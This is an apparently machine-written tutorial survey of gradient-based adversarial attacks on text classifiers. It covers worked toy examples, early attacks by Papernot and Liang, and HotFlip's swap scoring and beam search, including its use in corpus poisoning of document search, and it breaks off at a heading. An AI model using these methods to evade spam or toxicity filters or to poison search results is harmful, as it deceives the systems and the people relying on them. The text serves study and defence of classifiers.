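# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on text classifiers: HotFlip, universal triggers and Gumbel-softmax

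## Text classifiers, tokens and the problem of changing discrete input

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative film reviews. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps in sequence. Training on labelled examples sets the constants used in these steps, called parameters. An adversarial attack slightly changes a text so that the network predicts the wrong class, although a person would still pick the right one. The changed text is called an adversarial example, a term Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

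Gradient-based attacks use calculus to choose how to alter the input. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute how a slight change in each input number would affect its error, then adjust the numbers accordingly. This works almost directly on images, but text consists of separate symbols with nothing in between. The main methods for text work around this: HotFlip ranks symbol swaps, universal triggers are short phrases that cause a model to make errors on almost any input, and Gumbel-softmax attacks optimise probabilities over symbols.

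Four public datasets recur in the experiments. The last two concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

- AG News contains news items in four classes of equal size (World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology), 120,000 for training and 7,600 for testing, according to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, had three people rate every phrase in them from very negative to very positive; many later experiments use only two classes.
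- SNLI contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed photo captions to paid workers, who wrote one sentence that had to be true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that had to be false (contradiction).
- MNLI extends the task to 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, as Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) report in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its "matched" test set draws on the genres of the training data and its "mismatched" set on other genres, a division that *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) describes.

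### From a review to a loss

A classifier given the review "a good film" first splits it into tokens, the units that it processes. A token may be a character, a word or a piece of a word, depending on the model; here each word is one token. The vocabulary is the list of tokens that the model accepts, and in this example it has five entries. Each token has a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's index and 0 elsewhere. Each token also has an embedding, a vector of real numbers that the model uses to represent it. Training normally sets the embeddings, but the ones below are invented.

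| Token | One-hot vector | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| dull | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.2, 1.3) |
| film | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| fine | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.9, 0.4) |
| good | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1.2, 0.2) |

If the five embeddings are the rows of a matrix E, looking up a token is a matrix product. For "good", (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) · E = (1.2, 0.2), because the four zeros remove the other rows. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) write the lookup as a weighted sum over the whole vocabulary, where a one-hot vector puts all the weight on a single token.

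The network then combines the embeddings. The simplest possible classifier adds them, which gives h = (1.5, 0.5) for the three words. A second set of parameters turns h into one score per class. Let the positive score be the first number minus the second, and the negative score the reverse, so that the scores are 1 and −1. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

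p(positive) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.881  p(negative) ≈ 0.119

The cross-entropy loss J measures the model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, here −ln 0.881 ≈ 0.127. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Real classifiers differ mostly in what comes between the embeddings and the scores. The film-review classifier in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, plus one token for all the rest, and embeddings of 128 numbers. It passed these embeddings to a recurrent network, which processes tokens in order and carries a running state. Adding vectors ignores word order. Socher and colleagues instead designed a network that combines them along the grammatical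 tree of the sentence, so that the "not" in "not very good" acts on the phrase after it. Their model still begins with a matrix of embeddings and ends with softmax and cross-entropy.

### The gradient and the missing neighbour

The gradient of the loss with respect to an input is a vector with one partial derivative for each input number. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes when that number alone changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all of them in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the parameters, which are then adjusted to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. In the toy classifier, the gradient at the embedding of "good" is (−0.238, 0.238), so slightly lowering the first number or raising the second increases the loss.

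With an image the attacker can act on this at once. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifts every input number by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label and ∇ₓ J the gradient. In their best-known example ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, and the image looked unchanged. So slight a shift suffices because the effects add up. If a unit in the network multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m, the attack changes the unit's output by εmn. With 100,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, that comes to 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 7. Random noise has no such effect, since its contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits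 until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right; alterations about a sixteenth as large, chosen by optimisation, brought the accuracy to zero.

Applying the same step to the review, with ε = 0.1, moves the embedding of "good" from (1.2, 0.2) to (1.1, 0.3) and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.184. But no token has the embedding (1.1, 0.3), so no typed review can produce it. The nearest token is still "good", and rounding to it undoes the attack. With a step twice as long, the nearest token is "fine". "A fine film" has a loss of 0.313, but the classifier still labels it positive, with a probability of 0.73.

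In a real model, the space around each token is far emptier. With 128 coordinates, there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible patterns of positive and negative signs alone, and 10,000 tokens can occupy at most 10,000 of them. A step along the gradient will therefore almost never end on a token. Papernot and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied image methods to reviews. The set of legitimate embeddings is finite, so the attacker cannot set the coordinates freely.

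Image files are discrete too, since an 8-bit file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. But these levels are ordered and close together, so rounding to the nearest one barely weakens an image attack or changes how the image looks. A vocabulary has no such order, and "fine" and "good" are neighbours in the table only because it is sorted alphabetically.

Moving the one-hot vector instead of the embedding has the same problem. Putting a weight of 0.5 on each of "good" and "dull" gives the embedding (0.5, 0.75), which the network can process but which corresponds to no word. Gumbel-softmax attacks later used such mixtures as an intermediate stage, but an attacker who wants a text must still end with one token in each position.

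Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested attacks on both images and text. One gradient step with ε = 0.30, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 98.63% to 1.72%. On a spam filter, they tried a few preset edits, such as replacing the letter o with a zero, adding extra spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. In the examples shown, none of these edits got a previously caught message past the filter. The two results are not directly comparable, because the text edits were not optimised against the filter. The text result shows that unguided edits may achieve little, but not how well the filter would withstand guided ones.

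### Aims and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose in advance, for example by making the model classify a World item in AG News as Sports. With only two classes, the attacks have the same goal because there is only one wrong class. For a targeted attack on images, the attacker replaces y in the formula with the wanted label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which gives x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t)). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as one step of gradient descent, which lowers the loss for t.

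Attack methods depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs, which may be the probability of each class or, in the harder case, only the final label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge that includes the training data, and describes a range of "gray-box" cases between white-box and black-box. Few outsiders have full access to a commercial system, but NIST justifies assuming it as a test against the worst case. The assumption also suits developers who examine their own models. Surveys of text attacks also classify attacks by the size of the unit they change. *destroR* (2025) separates edits to characters and words from methods that regenerate whole sentences.

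White-box methods can still work against closed models through transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also succeeds against another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between two digit classifiers, one with hidden layers of 200 units and one with layers of 100. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to fool the larger one, while the larger misclassified only 6.6% of those altered to fool the smaller. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in either network, so the transferred errors came from the particular pattern of the changes. An attacker without access to a model's internals can therefore train a substitute, attack it, and try the results on the real target, though they may not work.

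### Too many combinations to try

The attacker's problem can now be written down. Given a text x with correct label y, find the altered text x′ that solves

maximise J(x′, y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ r

where d counts the edits and r is the budget. For a targeted attack, the attacker minimises J(x′, t) instead.

Because the vocabulary is finite, an attacker could in principle test every permitted text and keep the one that works best. Papernot and colleagues attacked film reviews that averaged 71 words, changing about nine words in each. With 9,999 possible replacements for each word, a 71-word review has about 710,000 single-word swaps, which a fast computer could check. Two swaps give about 2.5 × 10¹¹ texts, and nine give roughly 7 × 10⁴⁶. Even without insertions or deletions, testing all the nine-swap texts at a million per second would take more than 10³³ years.

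A stepwise search avoids the explosion by fixing one swap at a time. The usual form is beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step instead of only one. If the attacker scores every candidate by running the model, Ebrahimi and colleagues put the number of runs on the order of b · r · L · |V|, where b is the number of partial solutions, r the number of edits, L the number of positions and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Ten partial solutions and nine edits on the same review would need about 64 million runs. The attacker cannot step along the gradient, but can use it to choose which few of the 710,000 swaps to test on the model, which is the idea behind HotFlip.

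### What counts as a small change

For images, the limit d can simply be that no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to a change smaller than the camera's precision. Text has no equivalent threshold. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that readers easily see a changed letter or word, and that a spelling or grammar checker may correct it before the text reaches the model.

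The greater difficulty is that a small edit can change a text's meaning. Inserting "not" into "this is a good film" reverses the review with one edit, and Guo and colleagues use the same word to show that edit counts are a poor guide to changes in meaning. In the toy classifier, "dull" is the only replacement for "good" that gives a clearly negative verdict on the film. It lowers the positive probability to 0.047 and raises the loss to 3.05, the largest increase for that position. But "a dull film" is a negative review, so the classifier is right. Ebrahimi and colleagues likewise say that replacing "good" with "bad" should be expected to change the prediction. The formula above misses this because it keeps y at the old label after the true label has changed.

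Counting edits can also overstate a change in meaning. "Worth seeing" shares no word with "a good film" but means much the same. Distance between embeddings can understate a change, because embeddings learned from the contexts of words tend to place opposites near each other. As Socher and colleagues point out, antonyms often occur in similar contexts. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, can catch garbled sentences but not a reversal such as "this is not a good film", which is ordinary English.

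That leaves human judges, who are slow and do not always agree, even on unaltered text. When Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of 56,951 SNLI pairs, all five matched for 58.3% of the pairs, and individual labels agreed with the majority 89% of the time.

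## 2016 and 2017: the first attacks that used gradients on text

The first gradient attacks on text used two methods to deal with discrete tokens. Some researchers looked for a word whose embedding lay in roughly the direction the gradient indicated. Others used the gradient only to find the words a prediction depended on, then chose the edits by other means, partly by hand.

### Matching a word to the sign of the gradient

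Papernot and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory) in their film-review classifier. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory cell that can keep or discard information. The classifier averages the LSTM's outputs over all the words and turns the average into probabilities for "positive" and "negative". To attack it, the researchers unfolded the recurrent loop into a chain with one copy of the network per word. They then used the usual rules for derivatives to compute the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of each output with respect to each input number. For one word and one class, it contains 128 derivatives, one for each number in the word's embedding.

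The attack repeats a short loop:

1. Classify the review and note the predicted class.
2. Pick a word in the review.
3. Take the 128 derivatives of the predicted class's score with respect to that word's embedding, and keep only their signs.
4. Subtract the embedding of each vocabulary word from that of the original word, and choose the vocabulary word for which the signs of the result best match those from step 3.
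5. Make the replacement and classify again. If the class has not changed, return to step 2.

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, write step 4 as a formula:

new word = argmin over z in D of ‖ sign(xᵢ − z) − sign(Jᵢ) ‖

where xᵢ is the embedding of the original word, D the set of vocabulary embeddings and Jᵢ the derivatives. A good match means that the new word has lower values where high ones support the current class, and higher values where low ones do. The algorithm gives no rule for step 2. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes the words as randomly chosen, which can only be true of the position, since the signs determine the replacement.

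Keeping only the signs discards useful information, as the toy classifier from the previous section shows. Its positive score is the first number minus the second, so the derivatives at "good" are (1, −1) and the pattern to match is (+, −).

| Replacement for "good" | "good" minus replacement | Signs | Loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1.1, 0.1) | +, + | 0.693 |
| dull | (1.4, −1.1) | +, − | 3.05 |
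| film | (1.0, 0) | +, 0 | 0.693 |
| fine | (0.3, −0.2) | +, − | 0.313 |

"Dull" and "fine" both lie in the right direction and match perfectly, but "fine" does the least damage of the four because it is very close to "good". Exact ties are less likely with 128 numbers, but the rule still doesn't account for how far each number moves.

The attack by Papernot and colleagues succeeded on all 2,000 reviews. It changed an average of 9.18 words per review, or about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words. In one negative review they replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the classifier labeled "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" as positive.

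The loop has no limit on edits and stops only when the prediction changes, so the 100% error rate is less informative than the number of edits. But the paper counted those edits on the classifier's training reviews. The classifier labelled all of these correctly before the attack but only 78.21% of the test reviews, so it had partly memorised its training data. The paper also gives no figure for randomly chosen replacements, so the Jacobian's contribution is unknown.

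The researchers left grammar to future work, and the procedure has no step that preserves meaning. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this problem by changing "the best movie" to "the worst movie", which reverses the review.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* credits Papernot with the first attack on text, while Zhang and colleagues credit Jia and Liang, who misled reading-comprehension systems in 2017 by adding distracting sentences. Papernot's paper is earlier.

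### Hot phrases and edits by hand

*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) began by applying the fast gradient sign method directly to text. The main target was a classifier that processed text one character at a time and sorted encyclopedia entries from the DBpedia dataset into 14 classes. The method changed the prediction for an entry on a Suzuki motorcycle from Means of Transportation to Company, but it turned the opening into "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle". Changing only the characters with the largest gradients still produced the misspellings "purboce" and "matorcycle".

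They therefore stopped using the gradient to write text and used it to find important passages instead. For each of the 560,000 training entries, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors and marked the 50 characters with the largest values as "hot". A word with at least three hot characters was a hot word, and neighbouring hot words formed a hot phrase. For each class, they listed the hot phrases that recurred most often, to use as material for attacks. The list for the Building class began with "historic", which was hot 7,279 times, followed by "building" and "church". They ran the same computation on the entry under attack to find which of its phrases mattered most to the current prediction, and used this to decide where to edit.

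The attacker then inserts phrases from the target class, misspells phrases that support the current class, or removes dispensable words from them. Each row below shows one edit.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "historic" into an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange | Company, 99.7% | Building, 88.6% |
| Add an invented sentence about a romantic film to an entry on a light aircraft | Means of Transportation, 99.9% | Film, 90.2% |
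| Misspell "film" as "flim" | Film, 99.6% | Company, 99.0% |
| Remove "British" from an entry on a television series | Film, 95.5% | Film, 60.5% |

Removal alone was usually too weak, so the researchers often combined edits. In an entry on three historic roads in Boston, a removal, an insertion and a misspelling separately lowered the classifier's confidence in Building by 27.3, 17.5 and 10.1 points. Together, they made it classify the entry as Means of Transportation with 95.7% confidence.

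The systematic test had 26 cases. The researchers altered one Means of Transportation entry so that the classifier assigned it to each of the other 13 classes in turn, then altered one entry from each of those classes so that it was assigned to a different class. The average case needed 2.5 inserted phrases, one modified phrase and 0.6 removals. These 26 hand-built successes show that targeted attacks were possible, but they don't give a success rate for a typical entry.

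In a reading test, 23 students each classified ten original and ten altered texts, with 94.2% accuracy on the originals and 94.8% on the altered texts. When asked to mark anything that looked tampered with, they marked 240 places, but only 12 of these were among the 594 actual changes. Editing by hand therefore hid the attack far better than using the gradient directly. But the test measured only whether readers could name the topic and spot the edits. Readers can name the topic of an entry and miss the edit even when that edit adds a false statement, such as an invented film appearance.

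Altering each text this carefully took about 15 minutes and some human effort. Finding the phrases for all 14 classes took another 116 hours on a desktop computer.

The gradient may not have been necessary for finding important words in short texts, since repeated queries did nearly as well. In a black-box version, Liang and colleagues blanked out one word at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. This took 107 hours and found about 80% of the phrases the gradient had found, including every one used in their worked examples.

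Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, automated the edits. They complained that Liang's paper did not clearly explain how to choose phrases, and they could reimplement the method only approximately. Their own method uses the gradient to rank the words of a review by their contribution to the predicted class. It then goes through the words in that order, trying to remove an adverb, insert a word or make a replacement, until the class changes. Candidates come from synonyms, typing errors that happen to be real words ("god" for "good") and words whose sentiment depends on the film's genre. "Hilarious", for example, is praise for a comedy but not for a horror film. The gradient also helps to choose among the candidates, but the list is short, so the program never considers most of the vocabulary.

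### Shifted embeddings as a training method

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided the problem of finding a token because they did not need a text. They wanted a more accurate classifier, and shifted the embeddings during training to get one. If s is the list of all embeddings in a review, joined into one long vector, the shift is

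r = −ε · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

The loss is the negative of log p, so the shift raises it. Dividing by ‖g‖, the length of the gradient, gives the whole shift a fixed length ε. Training then lowers the loss on the original and the shifted embeddings together. A shift of length ε would hardly matter if the embeddings grew large enough during training, so the researchers rescaled them to a fixed variance. A second version, virtual adversarial training, searches for the shift that most changes the model's predicted probabilities. This requires no labels, so it can use unlabelled reviews.

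The shift follows the gradient and is not random, although people often call this method embedding noise. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 for testing, the ordinary classifier had an error rate of 7.39%. Training with random shifts on the labelled reviews lowered this only to 7.20%, while gradient shifts lowered it to 6.21% and the virtual version to 5.91%. But on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets, the virtual version used alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%.

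The training also rearranged the embeddings. "Bad" had been the third-nearest neighbour of "good", and after training with gradient shifts it was the nineteenth.

Miyato and colleagues did not present the method as a defence, because a shifted embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) still tried to interpret the shifts by finding the word closest to each one's direction. In a task on detecting grammatical errors, the closest word for the shift at "practise" was "UNFORTUNETELY", but the match was poor because the shifts hardly pointed towards any word.

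Sato's group then restricted each shift to a combination of the directions from a word to its ten nearest neighbours. The shift at "practise" now pointed to "play", the correct word in that sentence. The restriction did not reduce accuracy on IMDB, where the error was 6.08%, against 6.12% for their reimplementation of the original method. It also produced some readable attacks. For example, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" turned a negative prediction positive.

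### From a direction to a token

To produce actual words, an attacker could also change the embeddings freely and then replace each one with the word whose embedding is nearest. *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (2018) does this with methods developed for images, and reports altered texts that differ from the originals in only a few words. Liang and colleagues, however, found that many of the changes made the text unnatural, and that the method depended heavily on the size and quality of the embedding space. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) describes the output as "word-salad", because the method treats every word as equally vulnerable.

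Step size may explain part of this disagreement. Rounding undoes most short steps, as it did for "good" in the toy example, while a longer step changes more words, including many that did not need to change. In both cases, rounding picks the word nearest the end of the step, which may not be the word that most raises the loss. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) describes attacks through the embedding layer as efficient but with a poor success rate.

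Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, later found that rounding every position at once can undo much of what the optimisation achieves. They attacked BERT, a pretrained language model, by optimising a mixture of tokens at each position, a technique from the later Gumbel-softmax attacks, and then converting the mixtures into text. When they rounded all positions together, the attack loss, which they were trying to minimise, "explodes", and the model kept an accuracy of 43.7% on 1,000 AG News texts. When they rounded one position at a time and re-optimised the others after each step, accuracy fell to 2.7%. The second procedure also used about five times as many model queries, 496 against 102 per text, so extra computation may account for some of the gain.

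Ranking words by the size of their gradients avoids rounding but doesn't determine which token to substitute. In the toy classifier, all three words of "a good film" have the same gradient because the model adds their embeddings. But replacing "good" with "dull" raises the loss to 3.05, while replacing "a" or "film" with "dull" raises it only to 1.31. The effect of a swap depends on both the old token and the new one, and the size of the gradient at a position doesn't reflect either.

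Liang and colleagues had already computed the numbers needed to compare swaps. For "flim", they listed the derivatives for the one-hot entries of the letters that changed and confirmed that each change pushed the loss in the intended direction. Added up, their figures predict a rise of about 0.07 in the loss for Film and a fall of about 17.5 in the loss for Company. Both predictions had the right sign, but the first was far too small, since the probability of Film fell from 99.6% to at most 1%, which means a loss of at least 4.6. Liang's group took the misspelling from an existing list and used the derivatives only to check it, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues used such derivatives in HotFlip to rank all possible flips before choosing one.

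## 2018: HotFlip and the ranking of token swaps

HotFlip is a white-box attack that uses one gradient to estimate how much every possible token swap would raise a classifier's loss. Ebrahimi and colleagues presented it at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in July 2018. Their main experiments changed single characters, so "token" mostly means a character here, but the same mathematics applies to words and pieces of words.

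### The score for one swap

Suppose position i of a text holds token a, and the attacker considers replacing it with b. In the one-hot vector for that position, the swap lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. Written as a vector v, the change has −1 at a, 1 at b and 0 everywhere else. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss by following the current slope in a straight line:

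J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇ₓJ · v

Only two entries of v are not zero, so the last term reduces to a subtraction. The estimated change in loss is

∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

which is the gradient entry for b minus the gradient entry for a. Backpropagation computes a derivative for every entry, including those of tokens that do not occur in the text. One forward pass and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every swap at every position. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible flips, and the attacker only has to find the largest of 13,800 differences.

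The same score has a form that uses embeddings. The model uses the one-hot vector only to look up an embedding, so if g is the gradient of the loss at the embedding in position i, the chain rule gives e_b · g as the one-hot entry for b. The estimated change is then

(e_b − e_a) · g

The score is large when the swap moves the embedding a long way in a direction that raises the loss. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use this form of the score to attack translation systems. One matrix multiplication scores every word at every position, and they point out that this takes no more computation than the model's output scores do in an ordinary forward pass. Embedding gradients and one-hot gradients give exactly the same score if the model looks up embeddings with a matrix product, although *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes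 embedding gradients as more accurate.

If the position is fixed, e_a · g is the same for all candidates, so the attacker can drop it, as *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) does. The attacker has to keep the term when comparing swaps at different positions.

In the toy classifier from the earlier sections, g at "good" is (−0.238, 0.238). The estimates for the four possible replacements are:

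| Replacement for "good" | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.596 | 2.92 |
| a | 0.238 | 0.566 |
| film | 0.238 | 0.566 |
| fine | 0.119 | 0.186 |

All four estimates are too low, but their order is right. Unlike Papernot's sign-matching rule, the score distinguishes "dull" from "fine". It also helps the attacker choose which word to replace. The estimate for replacing "a" or "film" with "dull" is only 0.358, so the attacker correctly prefers to replace "good".

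### Insertions and deletions as chains of flips

The classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked gives each word a fixed number of character slots and fills the unused ones with a padding symbol. Deleting a character shifts the rest of the word one slot to the left, so the attacker can treat the deletion as several flips at once. To turn "ships" into "hips", the slots change from s to h, h to i, i to p, p to s, and s to padding. An insertion shifts characters to the right instead. Turning "past" into "pas!t" takes two flips, from t to "!" and from padding to t. In either case the estimate is the sum of the scores of the flips:

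Σₖ [∂J/∂xₖ(new character) − ∂J/∂xₖ(old character)]

where k runs over the slots that change. In an insertion the attacker chooses only the new character, and the spelling of the word determines all the other flips.

Longer chains add up more terms, so their scores are not directly comparable with that of a single flip. Each flip puts one −1 and one 1 into the change vector, which gives N flips a length of √(2N). Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the score by this length, which is about 1.41 for a single flip and 3.16 for the change from "ships" to "hips". Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tried two ways of normalising the vectors in a follow-up on translation, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, and found little effect, so this correction may not matter much. They also added an operation that swaps two neighbouring characters.

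### Searching for several edits

One edit is often not enough. After each edit the attacker computes a new gradient on the changed text, since the old one describes a text that no longer exists. HotFlip runs this as a beam search and ranks each partial solution by the sum of the estimates along its path. For three edits c₁, c₂ and c₃,

score = s(c₁ | x₀) + s(c₂ | x₁) + s(c₃ | x₂)

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ and x₂ are the texts after one and two edits, and s is the estimated change. The attacker can also use J(x₂) + s(c₃ | x₂), which replaces the earlier estimates with the true loss so far. This requires no extra pass, because the search has already computed J(x₂). In the classification experiments the two rankings had almost the same success rate, but in the translation study the version with the true loss did better.

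With a beam of width b and r edits, the search needs on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes, instead of the brL|V| runs needed to test every candidate. For b = 10, r = 20, L = 200 characters and |V| = 70 symbols, the figures are

- 10 × 20 = 200 passes in each direction with gradients
- 10 × 20 × 200 × 70 = 2.8 million forward passes without them.

Ebrahimi and colleagues timed both searches on 100 texts averaging 44 characters, using an 80-character alphabet. The gradient search used a beam of 10 and the true-loss search a beam of 5, and both fooled the classifier on every text.

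| Edits needed | Gradient search: share of texts | Time | True-loss search: share of texts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.11 s | 59% | 10.3 s |
| 2 | 29% | 0.93 s | 29% | 70.2 s |
| 3 or more | 37% | 2.7 s | 12% | 705 s |

The gradient search needed about one more flip on average, but it was 75 to 260 times faster across the three groups. The groups do not contain the same texts for both methods, so these ratios are only approximate. The extra flip shows that the gradient often fails to pick the best edit.

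### Where the straight line goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps its current slope all the way to the new token, but a flip is a jump between two separate points. A small example shows how badly this can fail. Take a model that reads one token with embedding (x, y) and computes

z = 2x + y − y²

The probability of the correct class is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The current token is (1, 0), which gives z = 2, a probability of 0.881 and a loss of 0.127. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is −0.119. At this point z rises by 2 for each unit of x and by 1 for each unit of y, so g = (−0.238, −0.119). The attacker has three candidates:

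| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change | True change | Probability of correct class after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0) | +0.191 | +0.386 | 0.60 |
| C | (0.5, −0.5) | +0.179 | +0.449 | 0.56 |
| B | (1, 3) | −0.358 | +3.891 | 0.02 |

For A, the estimate is (0.2 − 1) × (−0.238) = 0.191, which ranks A just above C, although C does more damage. The error for B is much larger. Near y = 0, raising y makes the model more confident, so the gradient predicts that B will lower the loss. But at y = 3, the y² term subtracts 9 from z while y adds only 3, and B is the only candidate that changes the predicted class.

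An attacker can correct the order of A and C by running the model on both and keeping the one with the higher loss. Later methods therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist, then test each candidate on it with a forward pass. This finds B only if the shortlist is long enough to include it, and B has the worst estimate.

HotFlip's follow-up study on translation measured the error in the gradient's estimates. It took sentences from a German test set, made the flip with the highest estimated rise in loss in every word, and compared the estimated rise with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The estimates also varied less than the true changes. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, tested single swaps in attacks on document search. The gradient ranked the best token first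 only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. Both results support using the estimate to narrow down the candidates rather than to choose the final swap.

Later attacks test different numbers of candidates. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* tests 50 per position. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, test 100 at a time to build passages that a search engine will return for many different queries. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, also test a shortlist, using gradients averaged over a batch of texts.

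Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured the benefit of such tests on a character-level classifier of toxic comments. They compared HotFlip at three beam widths with HotFlip+, which uses the estimates to discard weak flips and then runs the model on the rest. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities and needed many flips, so the researchers also gave averages for the other 85%.

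| Search | Average flips, all comments | Average flips, the other 85% | Time per attack (beam 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | not given |
| HotFlip, beam 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1 |
| HotFlip, beam 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| HotFlip, beam 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+, beam 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

On ordinary comments, a wider beam made almost no difference, while using real forward passes saved about half a flip. The wider beam keeps more partial solutions but still ranks them with the same imperfect estimates. It helped mainly with the profanity-filled comments.

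Another remedy is to consider only nearby tokens, where a straight line is more accurate. Michel and colleagues allowed only the ten nearest neighbours of the original word as replacements, partly for this reason and partly to preserve its meaning. *GlitchMiner*, a method for finding tokens that language models handle badly, also searches locally because its estimates fail for distant tokens. But this restriction excludes candidates such as B. When Michel and colleagues tested word-based LSTM translators, unrestricted swaps lowered a measure of translation quality by about 25%, and swaps among neighbours lowered it by about 15%. Part of that difference is presumably because unrestricted swaps change the sentence's meaning more, which should change the translation.

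The original HotFlip compares swaps at all positions, but attacks on document search had adapted it to pick a position at random and then look for the best token there. Su and colleagues describe HotFlip in this adapted form, which can waste many steps on positions with no useful swap. Their method shortlists the top five tokens at each of 30 positions instead of the top 150 at one. With a single planted passage, it succeeded on 80.92% of test queries against one search model, 15.24 points more than the version with random positions.

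The estimate also depends on the gradient accurately reflecting how the model behaves. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) altered a sentiment model so that its gradients pointed to the wrong tokens. HotFlip then typically wasted its first flip on the first token of the text. One flip changed 31.7% of the original model's predictions, but changing a similar share of the altered model's predictions took two flips.

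Despite these weaknesses, the score is still used without a shortlist. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the embedding form to choose token swaps in a model's written reasoning that are estimated to most harm another model trained on that reasoning. It applies the swap with the highest estimate and repeats.

### The attack on AG News

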